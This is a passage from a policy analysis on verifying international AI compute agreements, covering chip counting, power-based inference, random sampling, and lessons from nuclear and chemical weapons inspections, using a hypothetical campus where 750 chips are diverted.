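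Cameras cover the time between counts. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) treats material accounting as the fundamental safeguard and surveillance as a complement, and the same arrangement would suit chips. Camera footage cannot easily show whether a rack holds 72 chips or 71, but it can show a rack leaving the room. Cameras at the hall doors would record the transfer from hall 3 to hall 5, but cameras at the campus gates would miss it.

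Someone could feed a camera false images, and Avellar and Grunewald consider AI-generated video a serious threat to remote inspection. They suggest placing each camera in view of another, encrypting the video, and asking staff to do unexpected things during a live session. They still rate remote video below an in-person visit.

### Inferring chip numbers from power

A power meter runs continuously and reveals no serial numbers or customer names. The 750 chips account for about 1.5 of the 206 megawatts that the hypothetical campus's computers need. If all 750 were removed from one hall and nothing else changed, that hall's power use would fall by 5.2 per cent.

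Even a perfect power reading does not determine the number of chips, because other things that affect power use also change. A meter at the grid connection also measures cooling and other overheads. *Measured from the feed* (2026), on the environmental costs of AI video, combines European data on these overheads with Epoch AI's estimates for servers, and attributes only about 40 per cent of a facility's power to the boards that carry the AI chips. Suppose overheads at the invented campus are normally 20 per cent of the computers' power and rise to 21 per cent in a warm week. The extra cooling needs about 2.1 megawatts, which is more than the 1.8 megawatts, including overheads, that removing 750 chips would save.

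Meters on the computers' own supply in each hall would exclude the power used for cooling, but a chip's power use would still vary with the work it does. *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers* (2026) explains that moving data in and out of memory typically uses less power than intensive calculation, and that some servers may have no job at all.

The same power reading can come from very different numbers of chips, depending on whether they are training a model or answering users. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) model how a data centre's power varies over time. Under their parameters, one AI chip with its share of overheads averages roughly 1,020 watts when training a model and 675 watts when answering users. They chose the figures for answering users themselves, so the ratio is only indicative. At that ratio,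 a reading produced by 100,800 chips in training could also come from about 152,000 chips answering users.

A dishonest operator could also make up the difference in power use on purpose. After removing 750 chips, it would need each of the other 100,050 to use only 0.75 per cent more power. It could give them slightly more work, or plug in electric heaters instead.

For these reasons, an error of 1 per cent looks optimistic for a chip count inferred from power alone. At 5 per cent, the limit for one hall is about 2,370 chips, so even taking all 750 from a single hall would probably escape notice. Wasil and colleagues think a facility's energy use should allow a reasonable estimate of its computing, but warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power signature among the unsolved research problems. *Malaysia plans new law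 using data center power consumption* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) also gives the variability of power use as one objection to a plan to look for smuggled chips in this way.

Power meters are more useful for deciding when to inspect. If one hall's power draw suddenly fell by several megawatts, with no declared repair or change in workload, inspectors would have good reason to count the chips there.

### Shavit's sampling scheme and later work

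*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the best-known proposal for inspecting chips at random, predates most of this literature. It aims to verify compliance with rules on large training runs, which a simple count cannot do. (Chinchilla is a language model whose training run is one of the paper's examples.) Under the scheme, each chip's built-in software would save a copy of part of the model held in the chip's memory at random moments. It would also record a hash, a short code computed from the copy that can be used to check whether the copy has been changed but doesn't reveal its contents.

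Inspectors would then draw chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to supply matching records of a training run. A secure procedure would test whether that run could have produced the saved copy, while keeping the owner's data and models confidential. Inspectors would need to find only one chip from a forbidden run, so Shavit asked how many chips they would have to sample.

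Suppose that a run has already passed the size limit and occupies a fraction q of the chips for a whole monitoring period of T days. If each chip saves f copies a day on average and the verifier wants a detection probability of p, his formula for the sample s simplifies to

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT))).

On the invented campus, q is 750/100,800. At Shavit's rate of one copy every ten days, inspectors must sample 423 chips for a 95 per cent chance of detection over a 30-day period. That is slightly more than the 401 needed to find missing chips, because about 5 per cent of the chips used in the run would by chance have saved no copy in that period.

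The scheme also works against an operator that sets no chips aside and instead runs the forbidden training on every chip for 10 minutes and 43 seconds a day. Reading the copies saved on 135 chips is then enough. Each chip saves about three copies a month, and because every chip does some of the forbidden work, each copy is a new chance to catch it. If 750 chips did only forbidden work, all the copies on any one of them would show the same thing, so reading more than one would add no information.

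Shavit estimated that catching runs of about 10²⁵ operations worldwide would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 90 per cent detection. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. According to an Epoch AI count reported by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world now has about twice as many leading AI chips as he assumed. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the number of chips, so catching runs of the same size would now take around 470,000 a year if his other assumptions held. Catching only runs ten times larger would take about a tenth as many.

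Shavit presented his scheme as a design with open problems. Many existing chips lacked the security features it needed. A state with unlimited physical access to a chip can also defeat its protections, though inspectors might find the damage. Shavit had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only chips that the owner let the verifier monitor.

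Later researchers kept the random samples but relied less on the chips' own records. Scher and Thiergart judged that secure mechanisms on the chips were at least two years away and proposed physical checks of a random sample in the meantime. Baker and colleagues added devices outside the chips, such as power sensors and taps on the connections between chips. Engineers could fit some of these devices to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues also included national intelligence, whistleblowers and staff interviews. In their design, any of six approaches could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a state that defeated the logging software would still face the others.

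### Changes of use and undeclared sites

Even a perfect count of the chips on the campus would not detect in-place diversion, because no chips move. Power measurements might help. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between intensive calculation and a pause to exchange results, and the whole facility's power use rises and falls with them. Kimpson and colleagues designed a method to track this cycle even when its speed drifts.

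In their simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected 96 per cent or more of undisguised training runs, with 1 per cent false alarms. They then tried eight ways to disguise the training. The most effective, varying the amount of work in each cycle, concealed up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with 0.1 per cent false alarms. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent.

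These results come from simulated power data, and other work with a regular cycle can set off the alarm. They also apply to a training run that dominates the site. In the simulated data centre, the main job uses 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power, and several small training runs, each using 1.25 per cent of the peak, continue in the background whether or not there is a violation. A run on 750 of the invented campus's chips would account for about 0.74 per cent, less than each of the background runs that the method treats as normal. It would stand out more on a meter for one hall, where it would be 5.2 per cent of the load. If the forbidden customer did the same kind of work as everyone else, the power readings might not differ at any level.

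None of these checks can detect chips at a site that was never declared, because inspectors have no declared total to compare it with. Power use is a poor guide to where such a site might be, because many other facilities also use a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low, and a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some using up to 500 megawatts. The computers for the 750 chips from the invented campus would need only about 1.5 megawatts. There are many more places to look at that size, since the same estimate puts the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

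*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure that none has become a secret data centre. It notes that even classified government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels. Scher and Thiergart, who also prefer tracking chips, think searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, about 67 times as many as the operator diverts in the example.

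## How nuclear and chemical inspections set the unit

For half a century, nuclear inspectors have worked in plants whose owners have secrets and whose material could go missing in small amounts. Most work under agreements modelled on *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote it for states that had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

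Under the model agreement, a state keeps its accounts by material balance area. If the amounts that enter, leave and remain in an area do not balance, the difference is called "material unaccounted for". In the earlier netting example, this difference was 750 chips.

Inspectors also know how large a loss they are looking for. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives the goals for enrichment plants, which raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Inspectors should detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium within a year. For highly enriched uranium, which can be used directly in a weapon, the goal is 25 kilograms within a month. An agreement on chips would need similar figures before anyone could say whether a hall or a campus was the right unit.

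### Four criteria for drawing the boundary

Paragraph 46(b) of the model agreement gives the IAEA four criteria for drawing a material balance area.

The size of the area should be related to the accuracy of the balance. Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues (2009), in *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay*, show why this matters at a large enrichment plant. They assume the operator's instruments have an error of 0.2 per cent, the smallest the IAEA expects at any plant handling loose material. The alarm level is three standard errors. For the enriched product of a large modern plant, that is roughly 140 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, about 1.9 times the 75-kilogram goal. An operator who diverted that much would have an even chance of escaping the alarm. At a plant one-tenth the size with the same percentage error, the alarm level would be about 14 kilograms.

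For chips, the detection limit from the last section gives the largest unit in which a check can reliably reveal that 750 are missing. That is about 114,000 chips if the check has an error of 0.2 per cent, 22,800 at 1 per cent and 4,560 at 5 per cent. On the invented campus, a 0.2 per cent error would allow a single unit for the whole site, a 1 per cent error would require a separate unit for each hall, and a 5 per cent error would require units of about 63 racks. An operator who took a few chips from every unit could still stay below the limit in each.

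The IAEA should also take advantage of containment and surveillance, meaning walls, seals and cameras, to help show that nothing crossed the boundary unmeasured. For compute, this favours a data hall with two doors as the unit over a group of 63 racks in the middle of a room, and it counts against a cloud region whose boundary is defined only in a company's price list.

Several areas can be merged into one, even if they are at different sites, but only when the IAEA determines that this is consistent with its verification requirements. The inspectors therefore make this decision, not the operator, who has the most to gain from netting. A verifier with the same power over chips could accept one figure for seven halls if it had cameras at the hall doors, and require one for each hall if it did not.

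Finally, a state can request a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Under the IAEA text, such an area only "may be established", so approval is not automatic. The area gives the step its own boundary instead of hiding it inside a larger total, so inspectors can concentrate on what crosses the boundary and need to see less of what happens inside.

Suppose the tenant of hall 7 wants to keep its network layout secret, and the verifier agrees to treat the hall as a special area. The account opens with 14,400 chips. During the year, 300 new chips arrive and 300 old ones leave, so 14,400 should remain. The verifier can watch the arrivals and departures from the door, but someone still has to confirm the closing stock. The operator could bring out a random sample of chips by serial number, much as Avellar and Grunewald suggest for export checks. A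 special area would therefore protect the tenant's layout, but the verifier would still learn exactly how many chips the tenant used, and so the size of its contract.

According to Durst and colleagues, operators in practice typically define the areas themselves, following the models used at similar plants and taking advice from the IAEA.

### Exact figures for a few readers

The model agreement protects industrial secrets mainly by limiting who sees the figures. Paragraph 5 requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and forbids it to pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It may share the information with staff who need it for their work and with its Board of Governors, on which member states sit, but only as far as the agency's duties require. The IAEA can publish summary information on the nuclear material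 under safeguards if the Board and the states concerned agree.

Paragraph 8 allows the IAEA to ask only for the minimum information it needs to do its job. If a state regards a design document as particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to read it on the state's premises. The state then need not send a copy, as long as inspectors can examine the document again. An IAEA guide for designers of enrichment plants suggests keeping such documents in a controlled area on site, under the seals of both the agency and the state. Neither side can then open the area or swap a drawing without the other noticing.

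This would suit a campus's network plan, which a verifier enforcing a training limit needs and a developer may want to hide. An inspector could read the plan at the data centre and compare it with the cables, so the verifier's headquarters would never hold a copy that someone could steal. The inspector would still remember the plan. Under paragraph 9, a state can object to individual inspectors, which would help a firm that feared an inspector's ties to a competitor. Repeated refusals that impede inspections are referred to the Board.

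The IAEA receives detailed material accounts and keeps them confidential, but its inspectors see relatively little of the plant. States report each month's changes in each area's inventory within 30 days of the end of that month. After each physical stocktaking, they send a balance with a list of every batch. On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and look at the records. For wider access, they need a special inspection, which starts with consultations with the state.

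### The dispute over centrifuge halls

Gas centrifuge plants were the hardest test of these rules. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Operators pipe many centrifuges together into a cascade, which enriches the gas in steps. The machines in a cascade hall use valuable technology, and someone who studied them closely might learn to build a plant in secret. But the hall is also where a dishonest operator would make highly enriched uranium.

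One early confrontation took place at Almelo in the Netherlands. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an oral history from PNNL, a US national laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors were refused entry to the plant. He says they could work outside the halls, but could not then give assurance that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared. His dates are unreliable, since he places the negotiations in 1985, after other sources say they ended, but the dispute is well documented. Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017) uses government documents released by the United States, Britain and Germany to show that disagreements, especially over inspectors' access to sensitive areas, delayed a common approach for more than a decade.

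In November 1980, the six states that held the technology set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. The six were Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia. The first three ran a joint enrichment business and tried to agree on a common position. By late 1981, according to Walker, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch government would carry out its threat to settle on its own the terms for Almelo.

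The project had to work out what inspectors would gain by entering the halls. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) studied this question for a plant then under construction at Portsmouth, Ohio, in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, a paper for one of the project's working groups. They concluded that access could help inspectors find undeclared feed equipment, undeclared withdrawal points, hidden stocks of waste, modified cascades and highly enriched uranium. They considered 290 combinations of instruments, methods and aims, judged 84 of them feasible and narrowed these to ten candidate strategies. They stressed that nobody had yet shown that the strategies would work.

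Gordon and colleagues also looked for ways to keep inspectors out of the most sensitive areas. Inspectors could install radiation monitors and either service them directly or leave the servicing to plant staff, who would swap sealed modules while inspectors elsewhere checked the signals. In the most restrictive version for portable instruments, plant staff would carry a sealed instrument around the hall while the inspector waited outside. The inspector would need proof of where the instrument had been and that the staff had used it properly. The American team considered this the most technically difficult option and thought it might not be feasible.

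On 4 February 1983, the project settled on "limited frequency unannounced access". Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, reports that the participants considered this the best solution for commercial plants in treaty states. The approach combined visits to the cascade halls with checks outside them. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, all holders of the technology were to accept it. An operator would therefore not have to disclose more than its foreign competitors did.

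### What inspectors could see, and when

According to the IAEA guide, inspectors in a cascade hall look for new valves, pipes that are not on the drawings, changes to the cascade, and places where someone could add or withdraw gas. The operator can lead them along a fixed route that shows the necessary piping while walls or screens hide the centrifuge technology. Curtains and covers over equipment are a last resort, used when keeping inspectors out of an area would not protect the secret adequately.

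The project also chose a measurement that reveals very little. During a visit, inspectors use a radiation instrument to test whether the gas is below 20 per cent uranium-235, the upper limit for low-enriched uranium. The yes-or-no result is enough to show whether the plant is making highly enriched uranium.

The model agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for some routine inspections and a week for the rest (quoted in slides from Nuclear Policy 101, 2025). The state may send escorts, as long as they do not delay the inspectors. A week would give an operator time to remove extra pipes from a cascade, so visits to the cascade halls had to be unannounced. Safeguards specialists usually describe the 1983 approach as allowing 4 to 12 such visits a year, depending on the size of the plant, with entry within two hours of the request. An operator could cover a few machines in that time but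 probably could not rebuild a cascade.

The compromise left one kind of cheating uncovered. An operator could secretly feed undeclared uranium into the plant, enrich it to the normal level and take it away for further enrichment elsewhere. The false accounts would still balance, because they would omit both the extra feed and the extra product. Boyer and colleagues point out that the 1983 approach did not explicitly address this, although the IAEA was still using the same basic approach in 2009.

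Visits to the halls could only partly fill the gap. They might reveal undeclared cylinders or feed equipment, but Gordon and colleagues had already classed access as irrelevant to detecting the enrichment step when an operator was making extra low-enriched uranium, because the cascade would be operating normally. The IAEA later began adding randomised inspections and "mailbox" declarations, which the operator files before knowing whether an inspector will come. Boyer and colleagues also wanted unattended instruments on the pipes to measure the gas's flow and enrichment without exposing the operator's equipment or settings.

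Since the 1990s, the Additional Protocol has extended the IAEA's access to places outside the normal accounts. The preamble to the version published by the UK Government (2024) repeats the duty to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. To protect them, the standard protocol provides for "managed access", which lets a state ask for arrangements that keep inspectors away from proprietary information, for example by covering equipment or restricting a route. But the arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the place. The operator may therefore choose what to hide only if inspectors can check for undeclared material and activity in some other way.

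### Chemical production in bands

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 handles part of the same conflict by making the figures less precise. It sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 consists mainly of warfare agents with few peaceful uses, and Schedule 2 contains less widely used chemicals that could be turned into weapons. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene, which industry makes in bulk for plastics and armies have used as a poison gas.

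States declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical, but report each plant's production only as one of five bands. The last column of the table below shows how far a plant's production could fall without changing its band.

| Declared band for a Schedule 3 chemical | Largest fall that the band can hide |
|---|---|
| 30 to 200 tonnes | 170 tonnes |
| 200 to 1,000 tonnes | 800 tonnes |
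| 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes | 9,000 tonnes |
| 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes | 90,000 tonnes |
| Above 100,000 tonnes | No fixed limit |

For sites that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, the bands are wider still: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and above 10,000 tonnes. These declarations still keep plants separate. A competitor can learn that a plant exists and roughly how big it is, but not how well it did that year.

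States must also declare how much of each Schedule 3 chemical they produced, imported and exported nationally, with the trade broken down by partner country. Inspectors can then compare one state's exports with another's imports. But if a state has only one plant making a chemical, the national total reveals the production figure that the bands would otherwise conceal, just as a campus total reveals the figure for a sole tenant.

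The convention's Confidentiality Annex requires the inspecting organisation to ask for as little information as possible, classify what it receives by sensitivity and restrict access to staff who need it. But the annex also has the organisation routinely pass each state's annual declarations to the other member states, so that they can judge compliance. This is a good reason for states to make commercial figures less precise before submitting them. The IAEA can ask for exact figures more easily because it does not routinely share them with other member states.

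Bands are tolerable for Schedule 3 chemicals partly because inspectors check whether a plant's activities fit its declaration, and in particular whether it is making any Schedule 1 chemicals, without trying to account for every tonne. A forbidden substance in a reactor would be evidence of a violation whatever the plant's annual output. Declared plants have to give actual amounts for Schedule 2 chemicals, where the quantities matter more.

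If an agreement used the same bands for chips, a campus with 95,000 could lose 85,000 and stay in the band from 10,000 to 100,000. The invented campus, with 100,800, would be in the top band before and after it lost 750. To detect removals, a verifier would need exact figures or narrow bands. Wide bands could still be useful in the version of a declaration that other governments or the public receive. The second-largest tenant on the invented campus could estimate its rival's share closely from a rounded total, but "above 100,000" would give it no upper limit.

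### From uranium to chips

In one respect, chips are easier to account for than most of the material in an enrichment plant, because they can be counted. The IAEA guide distinguishes bulk material, such as gas or powder, from items that stay whole, such as fuel rods. Staff can split bulk material, mix it or change its form, so inspectors weigh and sample it, and every measurement has some error. Inspectors can count items and read their tags. If the count does not match the accounts, they generally examine the records rather than attribute the gap to measurement error.

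The model agreement's limits on routine inspection fit this difference. A reactor, whose fuel normally stays in discrete items, can receive at most one-sixth of a person-year of routine inspection annually. For most plants that handle low-enriched uranium in bulk, the annual maximum is one-third of a person-year plus an allowance that grows with the quantity of material. The limits also reflect other differences between the facilities, but they suggest that countable items need less inspection than bulk material.

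A complete count of serial numbers would therefore allow a larger accounting unit than a power measurement would. If inspectors could count every chip on the hypothetical campus at once, a single total would reveal 750 missing chips. The parties would need smaller units only if movements of chips between halls mattered or could cause errors in the count.

The comparison with fuel rods fails for in-place diversion, in which chips are put to a different use without being moved. A seal on a fuel container can show that nobody has opened it since the last visit, and the fuel has little use while it stays inside. But an operator can reassign the chips in a sealed rack to another customer without opening the rack.

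An enrichment plant's cascade hall is the closer parallel to a data centre, because both can be used for forbidden work without moving any machines. The IAEA guide therefore treats misuse of an enrichment plant as a separate problem from diversion of declared uranium. Inspectors have three advantages at an enrichment plant that they would mostly lack in a data centre.

To make highly enriched uranium, an operator may have to rearrange pipes, which takes time and is visible, but a data centre operator can reassign chips through software within minutes. If inspectors had to wait two hours at the gate, the operator could stop a forbidden job and start a permitted one before they came in. Unannounced visits would be more useful against the removal and substitution of chips, since bringing back 11 racks' worth in two hours would be much harder.

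Cables are an exception. If an agreement banned fast links between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, inspectors could look for undeclared cables much as they look for undeclared pipes. The operator could choose an inspection route that let them see the connections between groups but not the equipment inside them. The inspectors would also need to check that nobody could restore the banned links by changing the settings on switches already in place.

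Forbidden enrichment also leaves physical traces. The IAEA has collected environmental samples at enrichment plants since 1996 to look for uranium enriched beyond the declared level. A finished computation leaves nothing comparable on a chip unless someone has arranged to record it. Shavit proposes saving copies of a model at random moments to create such a trace.

A radiation instrument can tell highly enriched uranium from the ordinary product, but no physical property separates a permitted customer's computing work from a forbidden customer's if both run the same kind of program. This is closer to the case the 1983 approach left open, in which a plant enriched undeclared uranium to its normal level. The remedy there was to monitor what entered and left the plant. In a data centre, that would mean monitoring instructions and data, which firms guard more closely than information about how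 much hardware they have.

### A confidential inventory of hardware

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is the most direct attempt to adapt these tools. Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess states' nuclear programmes. She then considered how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it needed international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon it could start.

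One of these tools is the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of the type, quantity, form and location of all the nuclear material in a facility or material balance area. The IAEA uses it to draw up the balance. Krawec proposes a similar "Hardware Inventory Report", in which AI developers or data-centre operators would list all the hardware in use at a site, which could include chips, host processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. She proposes that a central authority receive the report in confidence, because she thinks developers might be more willing to take part if their systems stayed secret.

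This declaration is very detailed, and some of it looks hard to justify under the minimum-information rule in paragraph 8. A verifier looking for 750 missing chips needs their models, serial numbers and locations, but has little use for an inventory of disks. Networking equipment would matter under a limit on training runs, and cooling systems might help to check a power reading, so the right list depends on what the agreement forbids. Confidential submission would protect these details from competitors only as long as the authority kept them secure.

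Krawec calls the idea conceptually sound but rates its feasibility as low, because the report would require a central verification body with the power to make firms submit it, and no such body exists. She rates a public database of open-source information about AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's consent. Voluntary reporting by developers falls in between, since it needs their cooperation but no regulator.

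Her rating is a judgement about the near term and does not depend on any difficulty in counting chips. It applies most strongly to a system in which firms report directly to an international body. Under nuclear safeguards, the state instead runs a national accounting system, collects figures from its operators and passes them to the IAEA, which checks them independently. A government could similarly use domestic law to collect hardware inventories and then decide what to show a foreign verifier, but it would first have to want such an agreement enough to impose the reports on its own firms.

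## How states and firms weigh the costs

A government deciding whether to join an agreement has to compare what it would learn from its rivals' declarations with what its own would reveal. Its firms weigh the agreement differently, because they would bear most of the commercial cost and get little of the security benefit. Research on arms control deals mainly with the government's decision.

### How much openness a state can afford

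Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom agree to arm less because of the monitoring such an agreement needs. Two states that cut their forces in proportion could keep the same balance of power and save money, but each must be open enough for the other to be confident that it is complying. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn where the permitted ones are and how an attacker could destroy them.

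States can agree to limit arms only if they can prove their compliance without revealing so much that they endanger themselves. Otherwise they keep arming, even though they would prefer a deal they could trust. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War, three cases that by their estimate account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq's regime had reason to fear that what inspectors learned about its sites and security would help the United States attack it. Distrust and domestic politics also hindered agreement in all three cases, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to monitoring alone.

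The argument applies only partly to compute. Declaring a campus's total compute gives a rival little military advantage, since satellites already show roughly how big the campus is, though a detailed layout of its network could help a saboteur. Most of the remaining harm is commercial. A government can overrule or compensate a firm that worries about its prices, but it cannot resolve its own fear of attack in either way. Commercial confidentiality should therefore be easier to overcome than the obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe, unless a government sees its AI firms' lead as part of its national security.

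In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extend the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They think cooperation depends on distinguishability, meaning how easily an inspector can tell the military use from the civilian one, and on integration, meaning how widely the technology is used across the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also highly integrated, a close look exposes many things unrelated to the agreement. They expect the fewest agreements on technologies with both low distinguishability and high integration.

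Permitted and forbidden uses of AI computing seem hard to tell apart. A permitted customer and a forbidden one may run the same program on the same rack, in a data centre that also serves banks and ministries. But the difficulty depends partly on the rule. Inspectors need little access to check a limit on holdings, such as whether a building holds 100,800 chips, but they need a great deal to check a limit on use. The centrifuge bargain worked partly because one radiation reading could distinguish permitted from forbidden enrichment. For compute, the ban on fast links between groups of chips is one of the few proposed rules that inspectors could check almost as simply.

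### When no accounting unit suits both sides

Let A be the largest number of chips that one declared figure can cover while still allowing the verifier to detect the loss it cares about, and let B be the smallest number for which the inspected side is willing to declare a separate figure. A reporting unit can suit both sides only if B is no larger than A.

With a measurement error of 1 per cent, inspectors can reliably detect a loss of 750 chips only if each declared figure covers no more than about 22,800 chips, as in the discussion of material balance areas. If the operator accepts a figure for each hall of 14,400 chips, the parties can settle on the hall. If it refuses anything finer than the campus total of 100,800 chips, no unit satisfies both sides.

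The parties could still reach agreement by changing one of the numbers. Reducing the inspectors' counting error to 0.2 per cent would raise A to about 114,000, enough for the whole campus. A verifier willing to overlook losses of up to 3,300 chips could accept the campus total even with a counting error of 1 per cent. Or the parties could lower B by restricting who sees the figures, since an operator that would never publish hall totals might give them to a few inspectors. This last change would not weaken detection, but the operator would have to trust the verifier to keep the figures secret.

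An agreement between two states has to be acceptable to each as an inspected party. If one is willing to declare halls and the other only campuses, the larger of their two values of B applies. The less accurate of the two sets of inspections determines A.

A facility's size is also an imperfect measure of what a declaration exposes. Under the p% rule, an operator could reasonably accept a separate figure for a hall shared by 20 similar tenants but refuse one for a whole campus with a single tenant.

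Declaring hardware in smaller physical units cannot reveal in-place diversion, so the verifier needs either records of who used the chips or a rule about something it can count. What Vaynman and Volpe call low distinguishability causes the most difficulty here, because the records that would show whether diversion occurred are also the ones customers most want to keep private.

### What firms would choose

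Few firms have said publicly which accounting unit they would prefer, but their places in the supply chain suggest an answer.

A chip maker would probably prefer to declare shipments, because it already records what it sells and to whom, and it would like its responsibility to end at delivery. It would be less keen on a published list of chip models by owner, which would show competitors how its sales are split among customers. Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, could lose more from such a list because it would show how many of those chips they have made. Declaring aggregate total processing performance (TPP) would suit them better than declaring a count by model.

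The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body, criticized the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide export licensing system that the United States announced in January 2025 and never enforced. In comments to the US government, it objected to licensing mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA, 2025). The comments do not address declarations directly, but they suggest that chip makers would want any duty to declare compute to apply only to large clusters, which would exempt most of their customers.

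Cloud firms have good reason to prefer declaring compute by region. They move customers between machines and buildings all the time, and a regional total would let them continue without amending a declaration. It would also hide which buildings have empty halls. But they would prefer a smaller unit if they needed a licence above a certain threshold. A firm just below the threshold at each of several sites would not need a licence if each site were counted separately.

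A colocation operator would most naturally declare megawatts for each building or hall. It can meter the power itself, but to declare a chip count, it would have to vouch for information that came from the tenant and that it could not check without the tenant's permission. It would probably prefer that each tenant declare its own hardware directly to the verifier, which would also spare the operator from holding its customers' confidential information.

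Tenants would support direct declaration for a similar reason, since a landlord who knows exactly how many chips a tenant has installed has more bargaining power when the lease is renewed. A single total for the invented campus would hide the holdings of the tenant with 5,800 chips but not those of the tenant with 80,000. The larger tenant would want either a total over many campuses or a code number in place of its name, though verifiers most need to know about the largest tenants.

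### What host states, rivals and armed forces would choose

A host state earns money from data centres that mainly serve foreigners. It wants to know enough to reassure the country that supplies the chips, but it does not want to drive away the customers. To do both, its own ministry could collect a count for each site and tell a foreign government whether the site complied, without handing over the figures. The foreign government might not believe the ministry, because the host profits from the business it is supposed to police.

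Each rival state would like the other to declare its compute by rack while declaring its own only by region. An agreement would presumably apply the same unit to both, though the same unit can reveal more about one than the other. Permits, company statements and satellite images already reveal a good deal about American campuses, while Chinese firms publish little, so the United States would learn more from campus totals than China would. Counts by chip model would widen the gap by exposing China's chip production. Negotiators can set each dimension of granularity separately, so they could accept aggregate TPP instead of model counts in return for more frequent reports.

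The armed forces would prefer to declare nothing or, failing that, a single national figure for all classified sites, with no addresses. The European Union's energy rules for data centres already exempt those used exclusively for defence and civil protection. That exemption does little harm, because a missing site only makes the energy statistics less complete. In an agreement on compute, however, an exempt site would be an obvious destination for diverted chips.

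### The American rule of November 2026

The most detailed choice any government has made so far concerns Chinese companies renting time on advanced American chips in other countries, the practice behind the November dispute. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity.

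The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

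National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into hardware, which the bureau did not do. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed 12 million. The 750-chip diversion on the invented campus is based on this figure.

The threshold applies to restricted companies' combined use of a data centre's chips. A foreign data centre with 100,000 H100s could stay below it if those companies used only 700 of them, whichever racks those were in. The rule can therefore apply to in-place diversion, where chips are put to a different use without being moved. If a data centre starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence.

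The bureau relies on firms' own checks to identify the customers. A supplier must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. An operator that keeps its customers secret may therefore be unable to buy chips. But the checks consist largely of documents and statements, so a front company with convincing ownership papers could pass them. The published summaries of the rule include no requirement to meter what a customer's chips do.

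The rule also applies to a customer's own customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the bureau's explanation that the rule covers a company outside the restricted countries that trains AI models for, or supplies them to, a company inside those countries. An operator may need to ask its tenants about contracts that it is not party to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle the operator to the answers.

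#### Adding up sites and customers

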